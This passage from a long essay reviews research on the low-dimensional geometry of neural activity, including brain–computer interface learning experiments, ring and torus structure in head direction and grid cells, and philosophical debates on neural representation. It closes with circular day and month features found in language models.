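These numbers also depend on choices that have little to do with the brain. In another recording of about 10,000 neurons, made while mice behaved spontaneously, Stringer and colleagues needed 128 components to account for about 86% of the variance. They called this high-dimensional, but Humphries notes that it is only about 1% of the possible number, which others might call low. The microscope took two images per second, and finer timing would probably have revealed more dimensions, because neurons are less correlated over short intervals. But 128 could also be too high, because the method was linear and a curved surface can have fewer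 intrinsic dimensions than a linear method finds.

Humphries thinks the brain follows both principles. The best evidence for the strong one comes from systems that control simple movements or track simple quantities, such as the direction an animal faces. Many circuits also keep working after losing a few neurons, as expected if each signal is spread across many neurons. But if the brain computed only with a few shared signals, it would be hard to explain why mouse cortex has more than a hundred types of neuron, or why the branches of a single neuron can perform complex computations. Counting dimensions is not enough to establish the strong principle, and even interventions can mislead if they disturb other brain areas.

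In the essay *Dimensionality*, Perich (2026) argues that the two sets of findings do not really conflict. He thinks constrained laboratory tasks probably explain much of the low dimensionality in early studies, and notes that motor cortex activity has more dimensions when animals make a wider range of movements. He expects later estimates of both embedding and intrinsic dimensionality to be higher. But he also points out that activity could need 900 of 1,000 principal components and still have a much simpler structure that PCA cannot find. He warns that arguments over whether activity is high- or low-dimensional may distract from the neural processes that researchers want to understand. The dispute about reaching supports his warning, since Churchland, Lebedev and Kalidindi all looked for rotations within the first six principal components of their data and still disagreed about what causes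 them.

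## Brain–computer interfaces and whether the low-dimensional subspace is real

When recorded neural activity spans only ten dimensions, the neurons may be unable to produce other patterns, or the task may not have required them. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by using a brain–computer interface to reward an animal for producing patterns missing from the recording. Monkeys trained with such an interface quickly learn new uses for familiar patterns but struggle to produce unfamiliar ones. This is some of the best evidence that a low-dimensional subspace is more than a convenient summary of the data. It is harder to say whether it is also evidence for vehicles of representation.

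### A cursor driven by neurons

In these experiments, a computer converts the activity of recorded neurons into the movement of a cursor, and the animal earns juice by bringing the cursor to a target. The experimenter writes the conversion formula, called the mapping, and so knows exactly how every pattern of activity moves the cursor. The computer takes the place of the later cells in the colour and motion experiments, where nobody knew what those cells responded to.

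Suppose the computer reads four neurons, with rates r₁ to r₄ measured from their averages. Neurons 1 and 2 always rise and fall together, and so do neurons 3 and 4. Every pattern then has the form (a, a, b, b), and the activity stays on a plane in a four-dimensional state space. Let the mapping be

horizontal velocity = r₁ + r₂,  vertical velocity = r₃ + r₄.

The monkey moves the cursor right by raising a and up by raising b. If the experimenter swaps the two sums, the monkey has to raise b to go right, but every pattern it needs is still on the plane. If the experimenter instead exchanges neurons 2 and 3, the mapping becomes

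horizontal velocity = r₁ + r₃,  vertical velocity = r₂ + r₄.

Any pattern on the plane now gives a + b for both velocities, so the cursor can only move along a diagonal. To go straight right, the monkey needs a pattern such as (1, 0, 1, 0), in which the two neurons in each pair have different activity. The monkey might learn this as easily as the swap if the neurons had stayed in pairs only because the old mapping never required anything else. It should be much harder to learn if something constrains the paired neurons to fire together.

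### Learning within and outside the subspace

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, ran this test on two macaques, J and L, using 85 to 91 electrodes in the arm region of primary motor cortex. Each morning they applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA that separates fluctuations shared across electrodes from those unique to each. They kept ten shared factors and used the name "intrinsic manifold" for the space spanned by those factors. The space is flat, and Bayones and colleagues would call it a subspace. Steven Chase, a member of the team, explained the name in Nautilus' *Brains cling to old habits when learning new tricks*: "we think it's something really intrinsic to the brain".

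The mapping first reduced the activity to the ten factors and then converted them into cursor velocity. The researchers made a within-manifold change by shuffling the factors before the second step, and an outside-manifold change by shuffling the electrodes' signals before the first step. They chose shuffles that would disrupt control without making it hopeless, and then gave monkey J 600 trials and monkey L 400 to adapt.

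Learning scores ran from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for a full return to the performance before the change. The monkeys regained proficient control over 42 within-manifold sessions but stayed impaired over 54 outside-manifold sessions, and this difference was significant in each animal. When the old mapping returned after a within-manifold session, monkey J was briefly worse at it, as expected if it had learned something new. This after-effect was significantly smaller following outside-manifold sessions. Monkey L showed the same trend, but it was not significant.

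Within-manifold and outside-manifold changes were equally disruptive at first. This matters because, in the simulations of *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, outside-manifold changes caused larger errors even when nothing confined the network's activity to its manifold, so a large initial error is weak evidence of a constraint. Failure to recover is better evidence. Sadtler and colleagues also matched the two kinds of change for how far single neurons would have to shift their preferred directions. For monkey J, the outside-manifold changes left more possible solutions to search through, but they removed this difference for monkey L and still found that it learned within-manifold changes better.

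In *Learning by neural reassociation* (2018), Golub, Sadtler and colleagues examined how monkeys adapt over a few hours. The monkeys kept a fixed repertoire of neural activity patterns and learned to use them for different movements, even though other changes to their activity would have worked better.

Activity that has no effect on the cursor provides further evidence. Under the original mapping in the example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) move the cursor identically, so the difference between neurons 1 and 2 could vary freely if only the task's demands shaped the activity. *Constraints on neural redundancy* reports that in monkeys the activity that moved the cursor was coupled to the activity that had no effect, closely enough for the researchers to predict the distribution of the latter.

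Sadtler and colleagues concluded that low-dimensional projections can "reveal causal constraints on the activity attainable by networks of neurons". They changed which patterns earned juice, without stimulating or silencing any neurons, and the monkeys failed to produce the patterns that would have earned more. This is good evidence of a constraint, but the constraint could come from the connections within motor cortex or from its inputs. Suppose a monkey produces pattern a by aiming right and pattern b by aiming up. After the swap, it can move the cursor right by aiming up. But no aim produces (1, 0, 1, 0), so the monkey would fail at the other change even if motor cortex could produce any pattern when given the right input.

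### Longer training and reversed sequences

The constraint weakens with practice. In 2019 Oby and colleagues reported that new patterns of activity emerge when monkeys train for days instead of hours. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*, they also established a causal link between the new patterns and the new skill. The patent *Method of incremental training to create new patterns of physiological control signals* describes training in gradual steps and notes that the new patterns can lie inside or outside the intrinsic manifold.

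A plane extends indefinitely but the activity on it does not, so a new pattern can still lie inside the manifold. If *a* has never exceeded 5, the pattern (8, 8, 0, 0) is new but still on the plane. The fitted subspace is therefore only a rough guide to what a monkey can do. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, wrote that animals "could not adapt" when the required patterns lay outside the manifold. More accurately, they adapted poorly within a few hours.

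Oby and colleagues then tested whether monkeys can change the order of their neural activity patterns. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), they challenged monkeys to violate the natural time course of activity in motor cortex, including by reversing it. A reversed path passes through the same points in state space, so reversal requires no new patterns. The monkeys could see the goal on a screen and earn a reward for achieving it, but Carnegie Mellon University reports that they could not change the sequences.

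The 2025 experiment is relevant to the dispute about rotations during reaching. Lebedev and colleagues objected that rotations may show only that neurons fire in a consistent order. The experiment suggests that this order is not simply a habit the animal can drop for a reward, but it doesn't identify what produces the order. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, takes the result to show that the dynamics cannot change *rapidly*. Given what monkeys learned over days in 2019, the dynamics might still change slowly.

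### Similar activity in different animals

If the constraints come from brain features that all members of a species share, different animals should show similar low-dimensional activity. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested this with recordings from three monkeys reaching for eight targets. They reduced the activity in each session to ten principal components, which captured about 60% of the variance, and compared all 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys.

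The components of two animals can't be compared directly because the electrodes record different neurons in each. Safaie and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds one weighted sum of animal A's components and one of animal B's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from the same monkey. After this alignment, a decoder trained on one monkey predicted a second monkey's hand movements almost as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey.

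The procedure makes two assumptions. It pairs each moment in A's recording with one in B's, and the researchers used behaviour to choose the pairs, matching moments by target and by time from the start of the movement. It also treats two patterns of activity as the same if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. For example, if A's two components are (cos θ, sin θ) and B's are (10 cos θ, sin θ), both canonical correlations are 1, although A's variance is split equally between the components and 99% of B's lies along one. Safaie and colleagues got largely similar results with Procrustes analysis, which in its usual form can rotate, reflect and uniformly rescale the activity but not stretch it in one direction. Stretching therefore probably explains little of the match.

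A simpler explanation is that the animals' hands moved alike, since any two populations that follow the hand's position and speed should align to some extent. Yet the correlations were about as high while the monkeys were planning a reach, before they moved, although they still had the target in common. Surrogate data with the same covariances aligned significantly less well. Four mice pulling a joystick also showed preserved activity, in both motor cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that evolved much earlier. The mice's motor cortex correlations and the correlations between their movements were both lower than the monkeys'.

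Safaie and colleagues trained artificial networks to reproduce the monkeys' reaches and penalised some of them for activity that aligned with an earlier network's. The penalised networks still reached accurately, but their activity was less similar to the earlier network's. Networks can therefore behave similarly without having similar activity.

Safaie and colleagues attribute the similarity between animals to evolved, species-wide constraints on brain development. Their own network results weaken this explanation. The networks aligned better without the penalty, even though they started from different random connections and shared no evolutionary history. They did share an architecture, inputs and a training procedure, and comparable shared conditions may be enough to explain the similarity between monkeys.

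Alignment may depend on how animals solve a task as well as on what they do. The conference abstract *Preservation of neural dynamics across individuals during cognitive tasks* (2025) reports that alignment decreased when monkeys seemed to use different strategies for the same task, some relying more on remembering what had happened and others on anticipating what was coming.

### Finding the same pattern twice

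Realists about vehicles, such as Burnston, need to show that the patterns they identify exist outside the analysis. Mace argues that they have to find the same pattern at other times, in other brains and with other instruments, because a pattern that appears only once may be an artefact. But no two brains have the same neurons and connections, and activity changes even within one brain. Researchers therefore have to ignore some differences, for example by smoothing spike trains or averaging over animals. Mace calls this coarse-graining.

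Coarse-graining is harmless when the discarded details don't matter. We count "cat" and "CAT" as the same word because we know that capitals don't change the word. No accepted theory specifies which details of neural activity matter, so researchers might merge several vehicles into one, discard the feature that makes a pattern work, or settle on a pattern that the brain never uses. Mace concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice but not enough to support realism about vehicles.

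Mace objects to the argument that a pattern must be real if manipulating it changes behaviour, saying that interventions in the brain are too blunt to show which pattern had the effect. Brain–computer interfaces partly avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows exactly how the recorded activity moves the cursor.

In the 2014 experiment, Sadtler and colleagues coarse-grained the data heavily. They pooled all the spikes on each electrode, counted them in 45-millisecond bins, and kept ten factors. They also fitted the manifold afresh each day and did not need to show that it matched the previous day's. They repeatedly found that the subspace fitted in the morning predicted what the monkey could learn later that day. There would be no reason to expect this if the analysis had manufactured the pattern, so the finding answers the most sceptical version of Mace's worry.

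Sadtler and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify one subspace as the real one. The best-fitting number of dimensions ranged from 4 to 16 across days, and they thought they could probably have used a different number with similar results. The experiment also can't rule out that the brain uses spike timing finer than 45 milliseconds. Mace's later essay, *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, distinguishes uncertainty about a vehicle's boundaries from uncertainty about which of several candidates is the vehicle, and both kinds remain after this experiment.

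The interface provides a clear standard of sameness, since two patterns can be called equivalent if they move the cursor in the same way. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys learn a new mapping and then return to a familiar one. The activity behind the familiar task had changed to suit the new mapping better, but the monkeys' performance did not suffer. The new pattern had much the same effect on the cursor as the old one, even though the firing rates differed. Outside the laboratory, other neurons receive the output of motor cortex. Until we know which differences those neurons ignore, realists can apply this promising standard only to the interface.

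The alignment studies come closest to what Mace asks for. Safaie and colleagues found similar activity in different brains. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, used the same combination of methods in two people who imagined reaching, and found subspaces that were stable over 1,106 days in one person and 871 in the other. The 2018 study of wrist and grasping tasks had called the main patterns in motor cortex well preserved across tasks. But when Safaie and colleagues compared their results with that study's, they found that one monkey's activity differed more between two related tasks than two monkeys' activity did during the same task. Both descriptions can be correct, because whether activity counts as preserved depends on what it is compared with.

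Even a constraint that everyone accepts need not involve representation. Most people can't lift the ring finger fully without moving its neighbours. A recording of finger positions would therefore have fewer dimensions than the hand has joints, and people would struggle to learn poses outside that subspace, but the tendons that cause this limitation represent nothing. In reply to a comment on the later essay, Mace agreed that causal organisation provides much of the explanation, and that one could restate her concerns as problems about identifying causal structure. The interface experiments provide evidence about that structure, but showing that any part of it is a vehicle of representation requires a further argument.

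### Manifolds as a level of description

Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, defend a realist view of manifolds that doesn't depend on representation. They hold that a manifold describes "a meaningful biological entity", the collective states a population can take given its constraints. Some constraints are intrinsic, such as how the neurons are connected, and some are extrinsic, such as the animal's behaviour.

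On this definition, a manifold is the set of states that a neural population could visit. A recording contains only the states it did visit, so a subspace fitted by dimensionality reduction is an estimate of the manifold. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* adds that the manifold should be smooth, is probably curved, and should have fewer intrinsic dimensions than there are neurons.

The essay argues that the population is the right level at which to study behaviour because nearly every neuron's inputs and outputs are other neurons. It compares studying populations to summarising an article by its ideas instead of defining each word. The 2014 experiment gives the argument some empirical support. Remappings within the manifold and outside it required similar changes in single neurons' preferred directions, yet monkeys learned the within-manifold ones much better. Knowing whether a new mapping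 lay within the manifold therefore improved predictions of how well the monkeys would learn it. The essay also acknowledges that small numbers of specific cells can be essential for recalling a memory.

The definition has two problems. First, the patterns a population can produce depend on how long it has to learn, since monkeys can produce patterns after days that they could not produce within hours. Second, because the definition includes behaviour among the constraints, it does not distinguish patterns that the circuit cannot produce from patterns that the task never requires. The interface experiments help to distinguish them.

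Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, contrast research on manifolds with research that looks for circuit elements with specific functions and emphasises the connections between neurons. The two approaches are compatible. Manifold research describes the constraint on a population's activity, and circuit research may be needed to explain why the population has that manifold.

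Someone can accept all this and still doubt that there are representational vehicles, meaning physical states that carry content. A manifold is the set of states the population can occupy. If anything here is a vehicle, it is more likely to be the population's current position on the manifold, and we would still need to show what that position represents.

### The same pattern with a new effect

In the example with four neurons, the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) moves the cursor right at first, then up after the experimenter swaps the two sums. Golub and colleagues found that monkeys adapt in roughly this way, by reusing old patterns for new movements. A pattern's effect can therefore change while the neurons, the subspace and the pattern itself stay the same.

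On an account like Shea's, the pattern's content may also change. The monkey used to get juice when the pattern moved the cursor right and now gets it when the pattern moves the cursor up, so the pattern's directive content could change from "right" to "up". But if the monkey learned to aim right in order to move the cursor up, the pattern may still stand for a rightward aim. Motor cortex had been directing the arm long before anyone connected it to a cursor. The cursor movements are consistent with both interpretations.

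Some of the activity may not concern direction at all. Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021), in *Learning is shaped by abrupt changes in neural engagement*, examined the dimensions along which motor cortex activity varied most while monkeys steered a cursor through an interface. Activity along these dimensions changed abruptly after brief pauses in the task and after changes to the mapping, and it correlated with pupil size from trial to trial. Hennig and colleagues connect it with the monkey's engagement, so the largest dimensions of activity may have reflected engagement more than where the monkey was trying to move the cursor.

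## Rings and tori in cells that track heading and location

Fitting a task axis requires naming the variable first, but some researchers have worked out the shape of neural activity from the recordings alone and only then compared it with the animal's behavior. The activity forms a ring in cells that track head direction and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in cells that track location. Both shapes can persist during sleep, so it is hard to dismiss them as products of the task, but philosophers disagree about whether they amount to representations.

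### A ring that follows the head

A head direction cell fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction, which varies from cell to cell. In 2019 Chaudhuri and colleagues analysed recordings from seven mice that had foraged freely in an open space and then slept. The recordings came from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain with many head direction cells. The researchers used every cell recorded there, whether or not it responded to heading.

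The activity formed a ring, which Jazayeri and Ostojic compare to a twisted elastic band. Its intrinsic dimension was one, but it bent through many dimensions of the state space, and PCA often failed to show the ring. Chaudhuri and colleagues fitted a closed curve through the middle of the points and measured distance along it from an arbitrary start. They then assigned each moment of activity the position of the nearest point on the curve. They used the measured heading only at the end, to rotate the scale and, if necessary, reverse it.

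Position on the ring closely matched head direction, and equal distances along the ring corresponded to equal turns. The detailed results come from three of the seven mice, chosen because their typical error was below about 29°, so they reflect the best cases more than the usual one.

In one recording, the measured heading accounted for about 75% of the covariance between cells, and position on the ring for about 94%. Position on the ring had an advantage because the researchers computed it from the same cells whose activity it then explained. But the mouse's sense of direction may also have been wrong at times, or have run ahead of or behind its actual heading. If it was wrong, the gap between the measured heading and the angle on the ring might be a case of misrepresentation, although errors in measuring the heading would also produce a gap.

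Gao and colleagues had shown that a simple task can limit neural activity to a few dimensions. That is unlikely to explain the result here, because the activity varied along only one dimension while the mice's behaviour varied along at least five (two coordinates of location, heading, running speed and turning speed).

During REM sleep, the activity formed essentially the same ring, so the ring doesn't depend on the head moving. The activity drifted randomly around the ring, typically by about 30° in a quarter of a second in one mouse, whereas it moves smoothly when a mouse turns its head. When it strayed off the ring, it tended to return. In non-REM sleep, the activity formed a cone instead. The angle around the cone still matched the heading that a decoder trained on waking data would assign, and the distance from the tip varied with the cells' overall firing rate.

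### Finding a shape by counting its holes

People cannot see a ring in a thirty-dimensional cloud of points, so Chaudhuri and colleagues found it with persistent homology, a method that identifies shapes by their holes.

The method places a ball around every point and grows all the balls together. If twelve points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the balls are separate at first. When their radius reaches 0.26 (the sine of 15°), neighbouring balls touch and form a closed loop with a hole in the middle. The hole shrinks as the balls grow and disappears when their radius reaches 1 and they all meet at the centre.

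Noise creates holes too, but they usually close soon after they form. Four points that happen to lie at the corners of a square with sides of 0.2 form a hole when the radius reaches 0.1, and the hole closes at about 0.14. Researchers treat holes that last much longer than those in shuffled data as features of the shape.

The same procedure works in any number of dimensions and can detect enclosed cavities as well as loops. A ring is one connected piece with one loop. A hollow sphere has a cavity but no lasting loop, because a string tied around it can always slide off. A torus has a cavity and two independent loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole. Stretching or crumpling a shape does not change these counts.

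### A torus in grid cells

A grid cell in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fires at many places in a room, arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Grid cells form modules, and the patterns within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

Suppose every cell in a module fires once every 40 centimetres along a corridor. After the animal runs 40 centimetres, every cell is back at its starting rate, so the activity has gone once round a ring. On an open floor the pattern repeats in two directions, and each gives a loop. The result is a torus, the shape made by gluing together the opposite edges of one rhombus-shaped tile of the pattern.

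Detecting a torus in recorded activity takes many more cells than detecting a ring. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 units in three rats and identified six modules. They focused on grid cells not also tuned to head direction, which left 65 to 149 cells in each module. After reducing the activity to six principal components, they applied persistent cohomology, a close relative of persistent homology that can also assign each moment an angle around each loop.

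While the rats foraged in a square enclosure, activity in all six grid-cell modules had the topology of a torus, with one connected piece, two loops and one cavity. Each of these features persisted longer than any feature of the same kind in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

The open enclosure was not a severe test, because the torus found there mostly confirmed what the single cells had already suggested. Gardner and colleagues chose the grid cells by their repeating spatial patterns, so they used the rats' location to select the cells, though not to find the shape. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* explains that researchers expect a torus from the symmetry of the grid patterns alone.

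The recordings on an elevated track shaped like a wheel with spokes are better evidence. The track distorted the cells' regular firing patterns, but the torus remained. A cell's preferred position on it differed by only 32° on average between the enclosure and the track, compared with 136° when the researchers shuffled the cells. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than the rat's actual location did, although the researchers had again computed that position from the cells' own activity.

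Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In one module that lacked it in slow-wave sleep, it appeared once they restricted the analysis to cells that fire in bursts. In another, with only 72 cells, they found no torus in either stage. They write that the activity "invariably" lies on a torus, which is a little strong, but the cells' relative positions were well preserved wherever they found one.

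*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports a torus in the grid cell activity of head-fixed mice running on a wheel. The mice could only run forwards or backwards along a virtual track, so their movement had fewer dimensions than the activity.

*Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* notes that a ring or torus may arise because the inputs are themselves periodic, as head direction is, or because the network generates the periodic structure. Gardner and colleagues favour the second explanation for grid cells. They think the connections between the cells restrict them to a fixed set of joint activity patterns, which would explain why the torus persists when the surroundings change and during sleep. They allow that feedforward inputs from other cells may also contribute.

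Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, analysed recordings and a simple model and concluded that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus or the cells' hexagonal maps. If they are right about the oscillations, a clear torus may depend partly on rhythms that are not specific to location.

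### What the shape leaves open

These results are stronger evidence than a fitted task axis. A regression returns an axis for any variable the analyst names, but persistent homology is not guaranteed to find a long-lived ring. The same shape also reappeared when the animal's surroundings and behaviour changed, and the cells kept their relative positions. The ring and the torus would probably count as manifolds even under the strict usage that Bayones and colleagues recommend.

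A ring has no marked starting point or direction, however. If we divide it into twelve positions and the compass into twelve headings, there are about 479 million ways to pair them. Only 24 of those match neighbouring positions to neighbouring headings, because any of the twelve positions can stand for north and the headings can then run clockwise or anticlockwise. So if we already know that the ring stands for heading, its order rules out nearly every pairing. Chaudhuri and colleagues had to use the mouse's measured head direction to choose among the remaining 24.

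The bigger difficulty is that the ring could represent something other than heading. The time of day, the phase of an animal's stride and the orientation of a line on a screen are all cyclic, and language models have rings for the days of the week. The study of mice on a wheel also reports a ring in boundary vector cells, which respond to the distance and direction of walls. Tori are also ambiguous. Gardner and colleagues point out that the pitch and compass direction of a bat's head together form a torus, so a torus could represent a bat's head direction as well as a rat's location.

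In the rat's case, the torus doesn't match the shape of the floor it is supposed to represent, which is flat and has no loops. Each position on the torus corresponds to many places on the floor, so a single module could at best represent where the rat is within one repeating tile. Several modules together can distinguish positions over a longer distance. If one repeats every 30 centimetres along a corridor and another every 40, the pair repeats only every 120.

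The correspondence with places can also change while the torus stays the same. In the mice on the wheel, the torus persisted across sessions, but its alignment with the virtual track shifted when the experimenters changed the visual contrast or how far the scene moved with each turn of the wheel, and sometimes when they changed nothing. The same activity pattern then corresponded to a different place, but someone who saw only the torus would have missed the change.

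Methods that don't use labels can also find dimensions with no obvious interpretation. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a study by Low and colleagues of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex in navigating mice. The neural activity had about three intrinsic dimensions, but only two matched the animals' location.

### Matching structure and using it

A natural suggestion is that the ring represents heading because the two have the same structure. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that accomplishes some task by using a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain. A street map fits this definition.

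Without Shea's requirement that the system exploit the correspondence, structural correspondences are too easy to find. We could pair the twelve positions on the ring with the twelve headings at random, then call two positions "linked" if their headings are neighbours. The links would match the compass perfectly, but only because we defined them to. Shea's requirement rules this match out, because presumably nothing in the brain responds to our invented links.

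The order of positions around the ring is a much better candidate. In the dark, a mouse has to update its sense of direction from how fast it is turning, so the activity needs to move round the ring at the same angular speed as the head. This works only if neighbouring positions stand for neighbouring headings. If the activity moves at only 90% of the head's speed, it will have covered 324° after a full turn of the head and will be 36° out.

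The sleep recordings are indirect evidence that some input can push the activity round the ring. In REM sleep, the variance of the drift grew 20 to 50 times as fast as a model with independent noise in each neuron predicted. Independent noise mostly pushes the activity off the ring, because very few directions in state space run along it. A shared input that pushes along the ring would explain the faster drift, and the same input could carry the speed of turning when the mouse is awake.

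Even this may not be enough for Shea to call the ring a structural representation. He distinguishes structural representation from a system of states that is merely organised, as when a higher firing rate stands for a larger quantity. Later processing can respond systematically to each state in such a system even if the relations between states don't represent anything. He thinks the hippocampal map goes further, because the relations between its cells stand for relations between places. If later cells use only the current position on the ring, the ring is merely organised. Updating does rely on which positions are neighbours, but it doesn't require the brain to compare two headings, so updating is a borderline case. It would still be reasonable to say that the current position represents the heading, because it correlates with the heading and the brain uses it.

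Artiga doubts that the notion of structural representation can help settle whether cognitive processes are representational, as philosophers want it to. He argues that its usefulness for this purpose is unclear on any interpretation of the concept. The ring illustrates the difficulty, because the hard question is how the brain uses it, and we would face that question whether or not we called the ring a structural representation.

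### Whether anyone has observed a neural representation

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, think the question of use has an answer in many parts of the brain. They argue that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate representations, which are therefore as real as neurons. For sensory representations they require that

1. a signal carries information about something outside the system,
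2. a range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar external states, and
3. the system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

One of their main examples is the middle temporal area. Salzman, Britten and Newsome biased monkeys' reports of motion by stimulating cells there, and in 1988 Newsome and Pare found that chemically inactivating the area severely impaired monkeys' judgements of motion but not other visual judgements. These interventions are good evidence for the third condition.

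Thomson and Piccinini leave representations of space out of their survey, but their conditions are easy to apply to the head direction ring, which satisfies the first two unusually well. Neither Chaudhuri's experiment nor Gardner's tested the third. The animals were foraging for scattered food, and nobody checked whether a wrong position on the ring or torus made them go the wrong way. So by Thomson and Piccinini's standard, the two experiments found excellent candidates for representations but did not establish that they are representations.

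Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, applies a different standard to representations that work like maps, which some philosophers hope will show how content can play a causal role in the brain. On the account he adopts, the vehicle of such a representation must resemble its target in structure, with its parts matching parts of the target one to one. The resemblance must guide action, and must be able to do so even when the target isn't currently affecting the vehicle. The system must also be able to detect errors.

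He argues that the space of a population's possible responses can't meet the first of these conditions. The parts of a street map are all present at once, but a population can produce only one pattern of activity at a time. The resemblance therefore holds between a set of patterns and a set of targets, and a set is not a physical part of the brain. The argument applies to the ring because the activity is at only one point on it at any moment, and the other points are states the population could be in but isn't.

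Shea's definition avoids the objection by allowing a structural representation to be a collection of vehicles. Facchin replies that the parts of a map represent only because the whole does, and that a collection spread over time can't be a component of a mechanism. But he also describes "carriers of structural content", individual states that get their content from their place in a set whose relations match those of the target. A single point on the ring could be one. He denies only that such states are the map-like vehicles some philosophers need. He therefore disagrees with Thomson and Piccinini less than the two titles suggest, because their conditions don't require a vehicle whose parts are all present at once.

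Facchin also objects to brain maps in general, because neurons typically respond to many things and so their responses don't correspond one to one with parts of the world. Head direction cells are an unusually good counterexample. Chaudhuri and colleagues found no sign of a second variable in the population's activity when the mice were awake, down to the level of the noise. The torus is a weaker counterexample, since each position on it corresponds to many places.

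Facchin mostly leaves spontaneous activity aside because researchers lack a way to connect it with what it might represent, though he accepts that it might contain map-like vehicles. The ring in REM sleep is essentially the same as the waking ring, so researchers can assign a heading to each sleeping state, which partly makes that connection. But Facchin's account also requires the resemblance to guide action when the target is absent, and a mouse isn't navigating while it sleeps.

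Both sides cite a 2016 experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, in which rats wore infrared sensors connected to the part of the brain that maps the surface of the body. Facchin notes that the rats learned to use the sensors even when the connections didn't follow the layout of that map, although they learned faster when the connections did. Thomson and Piccinini note that scrambling the connections after a rat had learned to use them left it disoriented. These findings are compatible, because the rats could learn without an orderly layout in the tissue but depended on a consistent relation between particular signals and particular directions in the world.

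The ring in the activity of head direction cells may matter even if the cells themselves aren't arranged in a ring in the brain. An experimenter could test whether a mouse uses this ring by shifting the activity a quarter of the way around it while the mouse stays still, then checking whether the mouse sets off 90° in the wrong direction.

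## Circles for days and months in language models

In language models, activations for the days of the week and the months of the year form rings, as the activity of head direction cells does in mice. Researchers have moved activations around these rings to see how the model's answers change. This takes a few lines of code, because they can read and overwrite any activation. The equivalent experiment in a mouse would be hard, since it would mean shifting the activity a quarter of the way round the ring while the mouse stays still. Researchers have also worked out why the rings form in language models.

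### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer changes the numbers by adding amounts to them, computed partly from earlier tokens and partly from the list itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. At any layer, the list for one token is a point in a state space with one axis per number.

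According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in this space, and an activation h is a weighted sum of a few of them:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …

Here the c's are concept directions and the a's are positive weights. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", whose activation might combine directions for France, capital cities and art, but not one for baseball. Models probably have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can only be nearly perpendicular.

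The hypothesis motivates a popular tool called the sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training penalises both approximation error and the use of many directions at once. Researchers hope that each direction in the dictionary will stand for one concept.

### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to look for exceptions to the hypothesis, namely features with two or more dimensions that do not break down into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude break down because they can vary independently. Dog breeds also break down, because only one breed applies at a time and a model can use a separate direction for each. A circle does not break down in either way. Knowing one of a point's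 coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are rotated.

The researchers grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, kept only one group's contribution to each activation at a time, and applied PCA. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked the overall strength of the feature.

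Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do the arithmetic they seem suited to.

In Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, the researchers moved the activation for the day named in a question to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle and concluded that the angle encodes the day. So these models use the circle to identify the day in the question. This establishes more than the recordings of head direction cells did,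 although the models might still work out the answer in a way that ignores the circle's order.

### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to how often words appear near one another. They start with word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and give each word one fixed vector. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors closely approximate how much more often the words occur together than chance predicts. A table of these values then determines how the vectors are arranged.

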